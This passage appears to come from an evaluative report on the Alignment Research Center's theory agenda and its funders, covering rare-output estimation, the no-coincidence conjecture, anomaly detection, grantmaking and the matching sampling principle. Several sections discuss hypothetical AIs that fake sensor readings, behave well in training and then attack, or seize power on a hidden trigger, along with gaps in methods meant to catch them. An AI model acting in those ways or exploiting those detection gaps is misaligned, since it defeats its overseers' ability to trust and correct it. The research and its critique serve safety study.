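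ARC also had an early result on a real, though very small, network. It had supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved minimum levels of accuracy for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on a simple algorithmic task. Their shorter proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between the network's parts. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, approximated those interactions and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy. But a small network's accuracy can also be estimated by running it on random inputs, so a better test would be to estimate the probability of events too rare to find that way.

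### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran such a test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It was a first step towards estimating the chance of a catastrophe too rare to show up in trials, the use ARC had suggested in 2023.

In the experiment, a single unlikely token (a word or piece of a word) stood in for the catastrophe. Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, Python code and jumbled English words. For each kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens that the model would output with a probability between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. They found the true probabilities by running the models a very large number of times. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce a one-in-100,000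 token 0.65 times on average, and a one-in-a-billion token 0.00007 times.

Two of the four methods used *importance sampling*, which draws prompts from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If a prompt is 1,000 times more likely under the altered distribution, each success with that prompt counts as a thousandth of a success. One method alters the distribution at each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can make use of combinations of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

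The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which means running the model on ordinary prompts, recording its internal numbers, and extrapolating to events that never occurred in the sample. The more sophisticated one, quadratic logit decomposition, applies ARC's presumption of independence. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so any observed first part can be paired with any observed second part. About 65,000 observations then yield more than four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

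Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than always guessing the same number. Altering each position separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition still did worse than importance sampling when given more samples. This could be because it falsely assumes independence. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still be linked at the extremes, and more samples would not correct that error.

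*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's summary of the paper, still favoured activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that triggers the behaviour, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the code as random immediately gives a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup>. Importance sampling is also less useful for training, because finding bad prompts and training on them is ordinary adversarial training, which developers can already do.

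This is a fair point about what importance sampling can't do, but the experiment gives little reason to think that ARC's alternative can do it. Wu and Hilton could check their answers only for outputs common enough to appear in a very long run, so the experiment left out the cases where ARC expected an advantage. The hash is also an unusually easy case, because its output has no structure that anyone knows how to exploit, whereas a model waiting to misbehave would have a great deal of structure. ARC was more interested in extrapolation, so it didn't try more advanced sampling methods, which might have widened the gap.

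The setting was also artificial because every token in a prompt was random and independent of the others, and because a developer worried about a single output token could just block it. In *Low Probability Estimation*, his third post, Matolcsi (2025) praised the experiments but called them "a negative result for our methods". He later told a reader that first experiments could not be conclusive, but that the paper should not count as evidence for ARC's ideas either.

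Other researchers have since worked on the same problem with different methods. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for generating rare events and estimating their probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) proposes a way to measure the risk of rare harmful outputs. Their interest suggests that ARC chose a useful problem, whether or not its own method ends up solving it.

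### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan also assumes that the explanations it is looking for exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture.

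The conjecture is about *reversible* circuits, in which different inputs always produce different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. C has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has about a 2<sup>−*n*</sup> chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

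(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2*n*</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>.

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. By chance, roughly 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none does is about 10<sup>−445</sup>. Some circuits still have P because of how they work. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones.

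The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V that takes a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of reasonable length makes V accept, so V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonable length" mean that the program's running time and the length of π grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. In plain terms, any circuit with this unlikely property has a structure responsible for it that someone could point out, and most random circuits have no such structure.

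V can accept some circuits that don't have P, which makes its task much easier than checking a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. The same kind of estimate gives it about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having P, so V can accept it on the basis of the unchanged bits. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly says that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, as well as ARC, think NP = coNP is false. In the comments on the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think ARC's weaker conjecture is false too.

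ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023 and described its belief in it as "at least partly load-bearing" for the whole agenda. ARC said it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false. In its earlier statements, ARC had rarely named a result that would count so heavily against the programme.

But a donor could not expect an answer soon. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, provided that random circuits almost never have property P, as ARC expects. Refuting the conjecture outright would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A refutation that relied on some other unproved assumption might be easier. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, and it had not worked on the conjecture directly for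 some time.

A proof of the conjecture would show that the advice exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. In 2022, ARC had called finding explanations its main technical risk. The advice also might not describe a structure. ARC acknowledged that a checker could satisfy the conjecture in a way unrelated to explanations, and it thought an unsatisfying proof was more likely than an unsatisfying refutation. A simpler version of the conjecture, about counting triangles in networks of points, had already turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason.

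Matolcsi found the general principle dubious. His most awkward example was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it, so they had to suppose that it was false or that everyone had missed the reason. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that tables have been announced for every size up to 2,000 that had lacked one. These tables make the conjecture seem more likely but don't explain why it would be true.

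### Facts that a network cannot explain

Matolcsi worried most about real data. If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it continues with "Obama". The full explanation would include the 2008 election and the events that led up to it, but the network has only learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Matolcsi called facts like this *empirical regularities* and thought ARC would have to take them as given in its explanations.

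Once ARC accepts some facts without an explanation, it needs to know which facts still require one. "The model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" is a pattern in the data, and if ARC accepted that pattern too, it would learn nothing about whether the model was only pretending. Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities, and he came to think the project was most likely to fail at handling those regularities.

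Hilton replied that he cared less about the full plan than about an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He argued that such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's parts would be. Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting, but did not see how it could avoid empirical regularities and still have many uses. After more thought and discussion with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic alignment application, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still thought solving the formal problem first would be easier, but he now saw some value in working on both at once.

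Christiano replied in 2026 that he now thinks ARC should explain everything in a purely computational system, and that only facts about data from an unknown source need to be learned by observation. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than it could by playing out many games. ARC had once imagined treating even some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts. Christiano found that frightening, because ARC could then have treated "the model tells the truth" the same way.

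He would keep those learned facts as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model. But "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning system that favors simple facts would not adopt it as a basic fact about the world.

This is an improvement, since ARC can no longer blame unexplainable data if it fails to explain a chess program. It doesn't show that the separation will work for a language model, whose training data consist largely of people describing how they and others behave. Christiano said this area had received less attention than the others, and ARC could not test his answer until it could explain purely computational systems. A 2026 ARC essay says the team has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, though it now sees a set of well-defined technical questions there. The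 objection still applies, though more narrowly than in 2025.

### Dividing the effort

An explanation can also go too deep. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A program searching for good explanations would be rewarded for finding the connection, and might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity while the model's plan to deceive its owners went unexamined. ARC wanted to add only a little to the cost of training, so it needed a rule for dividing the effort, and Matolcsi knew of no good plan for one.

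ARC had tried assuming it had a reliable but very slow detector of catastrophic actions. The program could then start from the detector's alarm and work backwards to whatever in the model might set it off. Matolcsi replied that nobody knew how to work backwards in this way. For example, a fast chess program may often choose the same move as a slow one that checks every possible continuation, but there is no reason to expect their internal steps to correspond.

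By 2026 Christiano thought ARC no longer needed to divide the effort this way. Its estimators now have an adjustable computing budget. A single explanation, roughly as long as the model's list of parameters, would record the structure the model acquired in training. The estimator would use its budget to work out unimportant details when someone asked about them, so ARC would not have to choose between explaining gravity and explaining deception.

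If such an explanation can be found, that answers the objection as Matolcsi made it. Christiano acknowledged that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps, and that ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn. According to the same 2026 essay, the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

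### Tools, employees and other AIs

A model's success may also depend on things outside it. If it solves problems by running code or searching the web, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the code runs correctly or that the search results are accurate. ARC answered that the explanation needs only the information the model has. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens rather than what the model predicts will happen.

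Christiano answered that the explanation should contain facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator gives accurate results, and that ARC would learn these facts by training on predictions. This repeats his answer about real data, and ARC has not tested it any further in this case.

Behavior that depends on other agents is harder to explain. People explain why there is food in a shop by saying that the staff are competent and want to fill the shelves. An explanation of an AI that hires people or builds another AI will need similar steps. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond honestly and one that fakes the picture, so an explanation based on goals can fail to tell the owner which one it is.

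Christiano largely conceded this point. If an AI builds a successor, neither its owners nor the AI can be sure that the successor is aligned. ARC would offer the AI the same help it offers human researchers, but could not promise that every later system would be safe. This limit is reasonable, but it means that a donor who funds ARC's plan is paying for a way to align systems of the current kind, with no guarantee about any successors those systems build.

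### Detecting the wrong reasons

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), discussed ARC's hope of detecting when a model produces a good result for an unusual reason. ARC had already acknowledged the risk of false alarms, but Matolcsi expected them constantly, even over something as minor as a robber bringing a new kind of drill. His colleagues thought that only much stranger events would set off the alarm. Matolcsi doubted that they could properly debate this, since nobody had any idea what the algorithm would look like.

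ARC's best remedy was to ask what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan. If it carried out half of an honest defence, the robber might take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. If it carried out half of a faked defence, one camera might show the diamond while another showed an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this idea was clever and could be useful in some cases. But if the robber also attacks the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them all, and half of that defence would leave the cameras disagreeing. The owner would then reject an honest plan. ARC accepted that this was a weakness and had no solution.

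He also questioned whether a treacherous AI would be acting for an unusual reason. An AI that wants power might behave well in training and attack later for the same purpose.

These objections remain almost entirely unaddressed. Hilton named false alarms as one of the problems that worried him most. According to the 2026 essay, ARC has mostly put off work on anomaly detection, and its author doubts that anyone there can explain in detail how it would work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that people can already build. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

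ARC's other intended use, estimating rare events, faces a similar difficulty with real data. Matolcsi imagined a model that goes wrong only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts and the three are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. If they always occur together, the chance is 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on what people write, so looking inside the model may not reveal it.

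He also repeated an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI plans to seize power when it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can put the factors in a test prompt without already knowing them. Any test distribution would make them so improbable that the error in the estimate would hide the danger. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

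### What an insider could not explain

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%. He compared the project to a bridge across the Atlantic, with one group laying bricks in Liverpool and another building the approach road in New York. But he thought the team was very strong and had a decent chance of finding some useful technique along the way.

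The reason the posts came out only after he had left is more troubling for a funder. Soon after joining, he had volunteered, with ARC's support, to write public accounts of its plans. He kept putting it off because he could not present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. He "never managed to fully understand" their thinking, and he apologised for his part in how little ARC had published about its agenda.

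Matolcsi was a paid member of the team and could question its leaders directly, at least until Christiano left for the US government in April 2024. A funder with a few documents and an occasional call would have been in a worse position to judge the plan. Anyone who supported the full plan in those years was therefore relying heavily on the judgment of two people. That can be reasonable, since researchers often have good ideas before they can explain them. But a funder could not have checked the reasoning independently, and the plan could have been hard to explain either because it was deep or because it was confused.

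A vocal critic of ARC's agenda became less sceptical after a work trial there of about three months, and then wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, which they called a nuanced "I was wrong" post. Christiano's later replies are also much more definite than anything available to Matolcsi. He described the new answers as bolder and "more falsifiable", and thought this would help ARC succeed or fail faster.

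Matolcsi suggested an easier way to judge the work in the meantime. ARC's daily research had come to resemble ordinary interpretability, and he thought people should judge its results the same way, without marking it down for having had an ambitious plan. When he left, ARC was trying to explain small networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list. He said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks doing different tasks, and that it would give him hope for the larger plan. A funder could check for that result without understanding everything Christiano and Xu had in mind.

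## How grantmakers judged the work when there were few results to measure

Matolcsi spent more than a year on ARC's theory team without fully understanding its plan. ARC's funders had to judge the same plan from outside, and they have published very little about how they judged it. Open Philanthropy's public explanations contain no assessment of the research. SFF explains how it turns its assessors' opinions into grants, but not what those assessors thought of ARC. One assessor has also recommended ARC in two sentences of a guide for donors. Anything else about the funders' views has to be inferred from the sizes and dates of their grants.

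### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy justified its March 2022 grant by citing ARC's aim of finding alignment strategies for both present and future systems. ARC had no such strategy yet, so this described what success would look like. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same description in November. By then ARC's theory team had turned from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to explaining neural networks. The description covers both programmes, so readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy approved of the change or even considered it.

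The size of the November grant is slightly more informative. A funder that had come to doubt the researchers would be unlikely to give them almost five times as much. But ARC had just promised to give up its FTX money, so the increase may have had more to do with ARC's needs than with Open Philanthropy's view of its progress.

Open Philanthropy called its general approach "hits-based giving", which meant it was willing to make grants that would probably fail if a few successes could be large enough to make up for all the failures. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, and each has a 10% chance of producing something worth $30 million and otherwise produces nothing. On average the ten grants produce $30 million of value, three times what they cost. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. A funder can therefore choose well and still see every grant fail,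 and one failed grant is little evidence of a bad choice.

ARC looks like a natural candidate for this kind of giving, though Open Philanthropy never publicly applied the idea to it. The odds are hard to estimate. In the example, a grant is worth making if its chance of success is above one in 30, or about 3%. ARC's researchers usually gave their full plan a 10% to 20% chance, and Matolcsi gave it about zero. The plan is well worth funding if the researchers are right, but if Matolcsi is right, the money is wasted unless the research is useful in some other way. A funder would not find out who was right by the end of a two-year grant, because even the optimists didn't expect to finish by then.

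In 2025 Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for technical safety research, including work on how to estimate rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. Wu and Hilton had tried something close to this in their experiments on rare outputs. Open Philanthropy evidently thought the problem was worth paying for, but this doesn't show how it judged ARC, since applicants could propose quite different methods.

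### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF has been much more open about its method, which it calls the S-process. The S stands for "simulation", because the software lets donors and assessors try out many ways of delegating the money, as described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The details vary from round to round, but the basic steps are these:

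1. Groups apply, and the donors choose a handful of assessors, often six.
2. For each applicant, an assessor estimates how much good the first dollar would do, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The assessors discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.
4. The donors make similar estimates about the assessors, to show how much money they want each one to direct.
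5. The software hands out the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. At each step, an assessor's share goes to whichever applicant that assessor now values most, counting what the applicant has already received.

In the first round of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also let the donors adjust the final amounts.

In a simple example, two assessors, Ann and Bob, take turns allocating $600,000 between a theory group and an evaluations group, $100,000 at a time. Ann values the theory group's first dollar at 10 and thinks the group could use up to $500,000, so the value falls by 2 with each $100,000. She values the evaluations group's first dollar at 6, falling by 1 with each $100,000. Bob thinks the theory is worthless and values the evaluations group's first dollar at 9, falling by 1.5 with each $100,000.

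| Turn | Value of the next dollar to the theory group | Value of the next dollar to the evaluations group | Who gets the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Ann | 10 | 6 | Theory |
| 2, Bob | 0 | 9 | Evaluations |
| 3, Ann | 8 | 5 | Theory |
| 4, Bob | 0 | 7.5 | Evaluations |
| 5, Ann | 6 | 4 | Theory |
| 6, Bob | 0 | 6 | Evaluations |

Each group receives $300,000. If the software had averaged the two assessors' values and always given the next step to the group with the higher average, the theory group would have received $200,000.

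*SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) explains that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system intentionally favours, in general, projects that "at least one Recommender [assessor] is excited to fund" over those that excite every assessor. This helps research that few people understand. If only one assessor in six can follow the theory and thinks it is important, the other five can't vote it down. But one enthusiast who is wrong can also direct a lot of money to it, and a sceptic who has found the flaw can stop this only by persuading the enthusiast.

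The process also gives more to groups that could use a lot of money. Suppose Ann still values the theory group's first dollar at 10 but thinks it could use only $250,000. The value then falls by 4 with each step, and on her third turn she gives to the evaluations group instead. The theory group ends up with $200,000, although her opinion of its best work hasn't changed. A five-person theory team will tend to receive less than a growing evaluations team, even from an assessor who rates them equally, so the size of an SFF grant is a poor measure of how highly anyone rated the research.

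### What ARC's three recommendations suggest

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 28 recommendations from its second round of 2022, totaling about $9.5 million. The largest was $2,179,000 for ARC, 23% of the total, and the next largest was $1 million for Lightcone. At least one assessor must have been very keen on ARC and have thought it could use a great deal of money. Assessors could also publicly dissociate themselves from a grant, but none did so for any grant in that round, so the lack of objections to ARC's is only weak evidence that they all approved of it.

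The dates of the grant round suggest what work the assessors could judge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a deadline of 30 August for applications and a target of the end of November for sending out the money. ARC therefore probably applied before it knew it would lose its FTX grant, although the assessors may still have been revising their figures when FTX collapsed. They had probably also done most of their reading before 25 November, when Christiano published his account of how the new research followed from ELK. Unless ARC told them about the new direction privately, the theoretical work they could judge was mainly the ELK report and the contest. They may equally have been excited about the evaluations team, since the money was for general support.

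The 2023 recommendation of $3,247,000 was specifically for the evaluations team, and was again the largest of its round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), six people assessed the applications, three of whom agreed to be named: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo. The theory team received nothing from this round. The assessors may have preferred work with visible results, but it is just as likely that ARC applied only for its fastest-growing team.

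In 2024 ARC received $197,000, close to the middle of that round's grants and about 9% of the 2022 figure. By then the evaluations team had left, so ARC no longer had to fund it, and the theory team still had plenty of cash. The smaller amount therefore doesn't necessarily show a loss of confidence in the theory. One assessor has also given a more general reason for spending little on this kind of research.

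### A recommendation from an SFF assessor

That assessor was Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who took part in the SFF rounds of 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 he had limited funds and gave direct research a low priority, partly because he thought it was "sufficiently legible", meaning that outsiders could understand it well enough for other donors to fund it. This reasoning makes sense for many of the groups he had in mind, but it fits ARC poorly because ARC's theory is much harder to explain to a donor than METR's evaluations. He lists ARC with groups that do machine learning research rather than those that work on mathematics and decision theory.

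His guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), still recommends ARC. He gave it his highest confidence rating and thought it could use about $250,000 to $2 million. His reasons were that ARC had "a long track record of good work" and that Christiano "remained excited as of 2024". He called ARC "certainly a safe bet" for a donor who wanted to fund alignment research and had no particular person or small group in mind.

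The confidence rating means only that Mowshowitz was confident ARC was at least a good pick, not that he was confident its research would succeed. He left out any group he thought would be a poor use of extra money, so the guide is unlikely to contain harsh reviews. He did not discuss any of ARC's results or the objections Matolcsi had published that year, and he says he did not look deeply into this category in 2024.

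Christiano's enthusiasm is also weak evidence. He no longer worked at ARC and knew the research better than almost anyone, but ARC was built on his ideas. Most founders are excited about their own ideas, so it would have been worrying if he had lost interest.

Mowshowitz relied on other people's opinions for other technical groups too. He judged Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn, partly by the praise it had received from well-known researchers, because he was "not so great at evaluating papers directly". For CORAL, a group working on the mathematics of intelligent agents, he wished he had time to study the theory himself. He had spent well over the required hours on both of his recent SFF rounds but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant. He thought employees of AI companies were especially well placed to judge alignment research because they have the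 technical knowledge and contacts.

Mowshowitz also argues against demanding more evidence. He thinks researchers who constantly have to justify themselves will choose work that is easy to justify, and that this has already done great damage to academic science. He would give people who have done exceptional work a good deal of freedom afterwards, without making them prove their value every year. This is probably the best case for funding ARC without milestones, but it rests on trusting particular people, and the person with ARC's strongest record was working elsewhere when Mowshowitz made the argument.

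Small donors had even less reason to study ARC at the start, because at the end of 2021 it was hiring but not looking for donations. People who already knew ARC, or whom it approached, therefore made the first decisions to fund it.

### Personal ties

Several of those people knew ARC very well indeed.

- Christiano had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy.
- Ajeya Cotra was working at Open Philanthropy in December 2021, when she, Christiano and Xu published the ELK report. She is married to Christiano, and now works at METR.
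- Karnofsky was on ARC's board when Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, made both of its grants.
- Beth Barnes assessed applications for SFF in the second half of 2021, alongside Habryka and Mowshowitz, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). She joined ARC the next year, and in 2023 SFF recommended the $3,247,000 for the team she led.
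- Tallinn, ARC's largest known donor, gave Mowshowitz $200,000 in 2024, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists as an "unconditional gift".

None of this is evidence that anyone acted improperly. Barnes is not among the published assessors for the round that funded her team, and a writer who receives a gift from a donor with dozens of other grantees has no obvious reason to praise ARC. But Open Philanthropy's public explanations of its two grants don't mention Cotra or Karnofsky, and they don't record that anyone stood aside, though both may have done so. Open Philanthropy could have settled the question with a sentence on each page.

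SFF had a formal procedure for conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, assessors declared them at the start and voted on how to treat them. An assessor with a conflict could answer questions about a group but could not direct money to it. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but it is less effective against friendships that run through the whole field, because the group needs only one other enthusiastic assessor. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created SFF largely to take the decisions out of his own hands, so that people he met would have no reason to treat every conversation as a chance to raise money.

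There is a good argument for letting people who are close to the research decide whether to fund it. Cotra had worked through the ELK strategies in enough detail to write them down, and Karnofsky had entered the contest. A more distant funder would have had to rely on summaries, and Matolcsi's experience suggests that nobody could have written a good summary of the later plan. ARC in 2022 was also at the stage when new companies tend to get money from people who know the founders, before they have accounts to show strangers.

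The drawback is that the people who know the most are also likely to have the same blind spots. Someone who helped write the ELK report could judge whether a new strategy defeated the known counterexamples, but was in a worse position to ask whether ELK was the right problem or whether worst-case counterexamples were a sensible way to study it. Many researchers at MIRI, who knew the field equally well, doubted that ARC's goal was achievable. Nothing public suggests that a funder asked any of them for a review.

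Close ties also make a group look more widely endorsed than it is. Suppose a reviewer is twice as likely to recommend a good project as a bad one. Five independent recommendations would multiply the odds that the project is good by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. If four of the five reviewers just trust the fifth's opinion, the odds only double. ARC's supporters were somewhere between these extremes, and the list of grants doesn't show where.

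A funder could have got some independence by having the mathematics reviewed separately from its relevance to alignment. A complexity theorist with no interest in AI safety can judge whether a definition is precise, whether a theorem is new and whether a conjecture looks plausible, although only someone who knows the alignment problem can judge whether the work would help with it. An outside review of the mathematics would have cost a small fraction of a $1.25 million grant and would also have been useful to ARC.

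### Four tests a funder could have used

Funders could have asked four questions about ARC's theory without understanding the whole plan. In November 2022, when Open Philanthropy made its second grant, they would have got different answers than at the end of 2025.

| Question | November 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the researchers done important work before? | Yes. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. | Yes, but Christiano had been working for the government since April 2024. |
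| Could outsiders tell whether a proposed solution works? | Not for ELK, where ARC judged the entries itself. Only partly for heuristic estimators. | Yes for the no-coincidence conjecture, but not for anomaly detection. |
| Has the research produced anything useful in itself? | A well-known open problem, and a contest that brought people into the field. | Methods for estimating rare outputs, though ARC's favourite did worse than importance sampling. |
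| Has ARC made predictions that could clearly fail? | Only loose forecasts. | Yes, but nobody expects to settle the conjecture soon. |

In 2022 the only test ARC convincingly passed was its researchers' record, so anyone who funded its theory that year was mostly betting on Christiano. This was not unreasonable, since a person who has had one very influential idea is more likely than most to have another. But he had developed that idea at OpenAI, where he could test it on real models, and ARC's method was to work without such experiments. His record also supported ELK and heuristic explanations equally well, so it couldn't help a funder decide whether ARC had been right to move from one to the other.

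A clear problem is valuable because strangers can find mistakes in the work. Outsiders could work on the matrix problem of 2023, for example, without caring about AI. But researchers may drift towards whatever they can state precisely. A funder who looked only at clarity would have been very pleased with the no-coincidence conjecture, and might not have noticed that ARC had mostly put off anomaly detection, which was much closer to the original purpose.

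Matolcsi thought ARC's main plan would fail but expected it to produce useful by-products, so a donation could still do some good. METR was by far the most visible thing to come out of ARC, but the evaluations team did not use the theory team's ideas, so METR's success is very little evidence about heuristic explanations. It is a reason to fund Christiano's choice of colleagues, or small organisations that let a capable person start something new. The fair comparison for the theory team is with interpretability groups that had similar budgets, and no funder has published one.

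Predictions would have helped funders most, but ARC gave them few they could use. Christiano's forecast of a 25% chance of major progress on ELK within a year was honest and specific, but no single outcome could show it was wrong, because even perfectly calibrated 25% forecasts fail three times out of four. To judge his calibration, a funder would need a dozen or more such forecasts, each with a date and an agreed way to decide the result. Funders who give general support can ask for these without telling researchers what to work on. Before each grant, ARC could have written down what it expected to know by the end and how likely it thought it was to succeed. Neither Open Philanthropy nor SFF has published such a list, if they ever asked for one.

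## 2025 to 2026: a target that can fail, Christiano's return and who pays now

In 2025 ARC's theory team adopted a target that outsiders can check with a computer. Given a neural network's weights and a fixed amount of computation, ARC should be able to predict the network's average output at least as accurately as someone who uses the same amount of computation to run the network on random inputs. By mid-2026 ARC had met this target for random-weight networks that were wide and not too deep, but not for a trained network with only 432 parameters.

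### A budget for the estimator

Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and its error is easy to predict. With N runs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single run divided by N, so the typical error shrinks as 1/√N.

| Number of runs | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 |

Ten times the accuracy costs a hundred times the computing.

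The Alignment Research Center calls its target the *matching sampling principle*. It adds a budget to the heuristic estimator of 2022, which had to return a best guess but could take any amount of time. Let M be a type of network, θ its parameters, *x* a random input, and *c* a second input that sets the question. According to the principle, every M has an estimator G<sub>M</sub>, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for any ε above zero:

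- G<sub>M</sub>(θ, π, *c*, ε) takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, or less;
- its squared error, averaged over random *c*, is at most ε² times the average variance of a single run;
- G<sub>M</sub> is "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may use as much computing as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as 10,000 runs. The length of π can be at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ, so an explanation may be about as large as the network. The question *c* prevents a form of cheating, since π could simply contain the answer if there were only one question.

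ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it can give clear examples. Suppose an estimator first guesses that a network with *n* input bits always outputs 0, then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator would conclude that the average output is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it has learned about only those 100 inputs, and would raise its answer only if π gave a reason for the others to behave the same way.

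Knowing the structure can more than make up for this apparent handicap. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 502 of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits, or 49%. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. If π includes the fact that only those ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. With only 512 runs, it gains much less. Sampling would typically be wrong by 2.2 percentage points, and an estimator that checked half the settings and used 50% for the rest would be wrong by about 1.1. ARC therefore claims only that an estimator can always match sampling, though ARC expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

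A stronger version of the principle also covers finding the explanation. A second program watches the network being trained and builds π along the way, in about the same time as the training takes. Explaining a model might then double the cost of training it, which ARC would accept to avoid a catastrophe. ARC's 2026 essay also gives a theoretical reason for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could explain the network by studying them after training.

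The principle is only that a good estimator exists, so failing to find one doesn't refute it. But each attempt on a particular kind of network has a clear result, because the method either matches sampling with the same amount of compute or falls short.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC started with random problems, which have no learned structure to explain. In 2025 it found a method that matched sampling at estimating how often a random point falls on the right side of every plane in a random set. It then extended the method to random logic formulas and the permanent of a random matrix.

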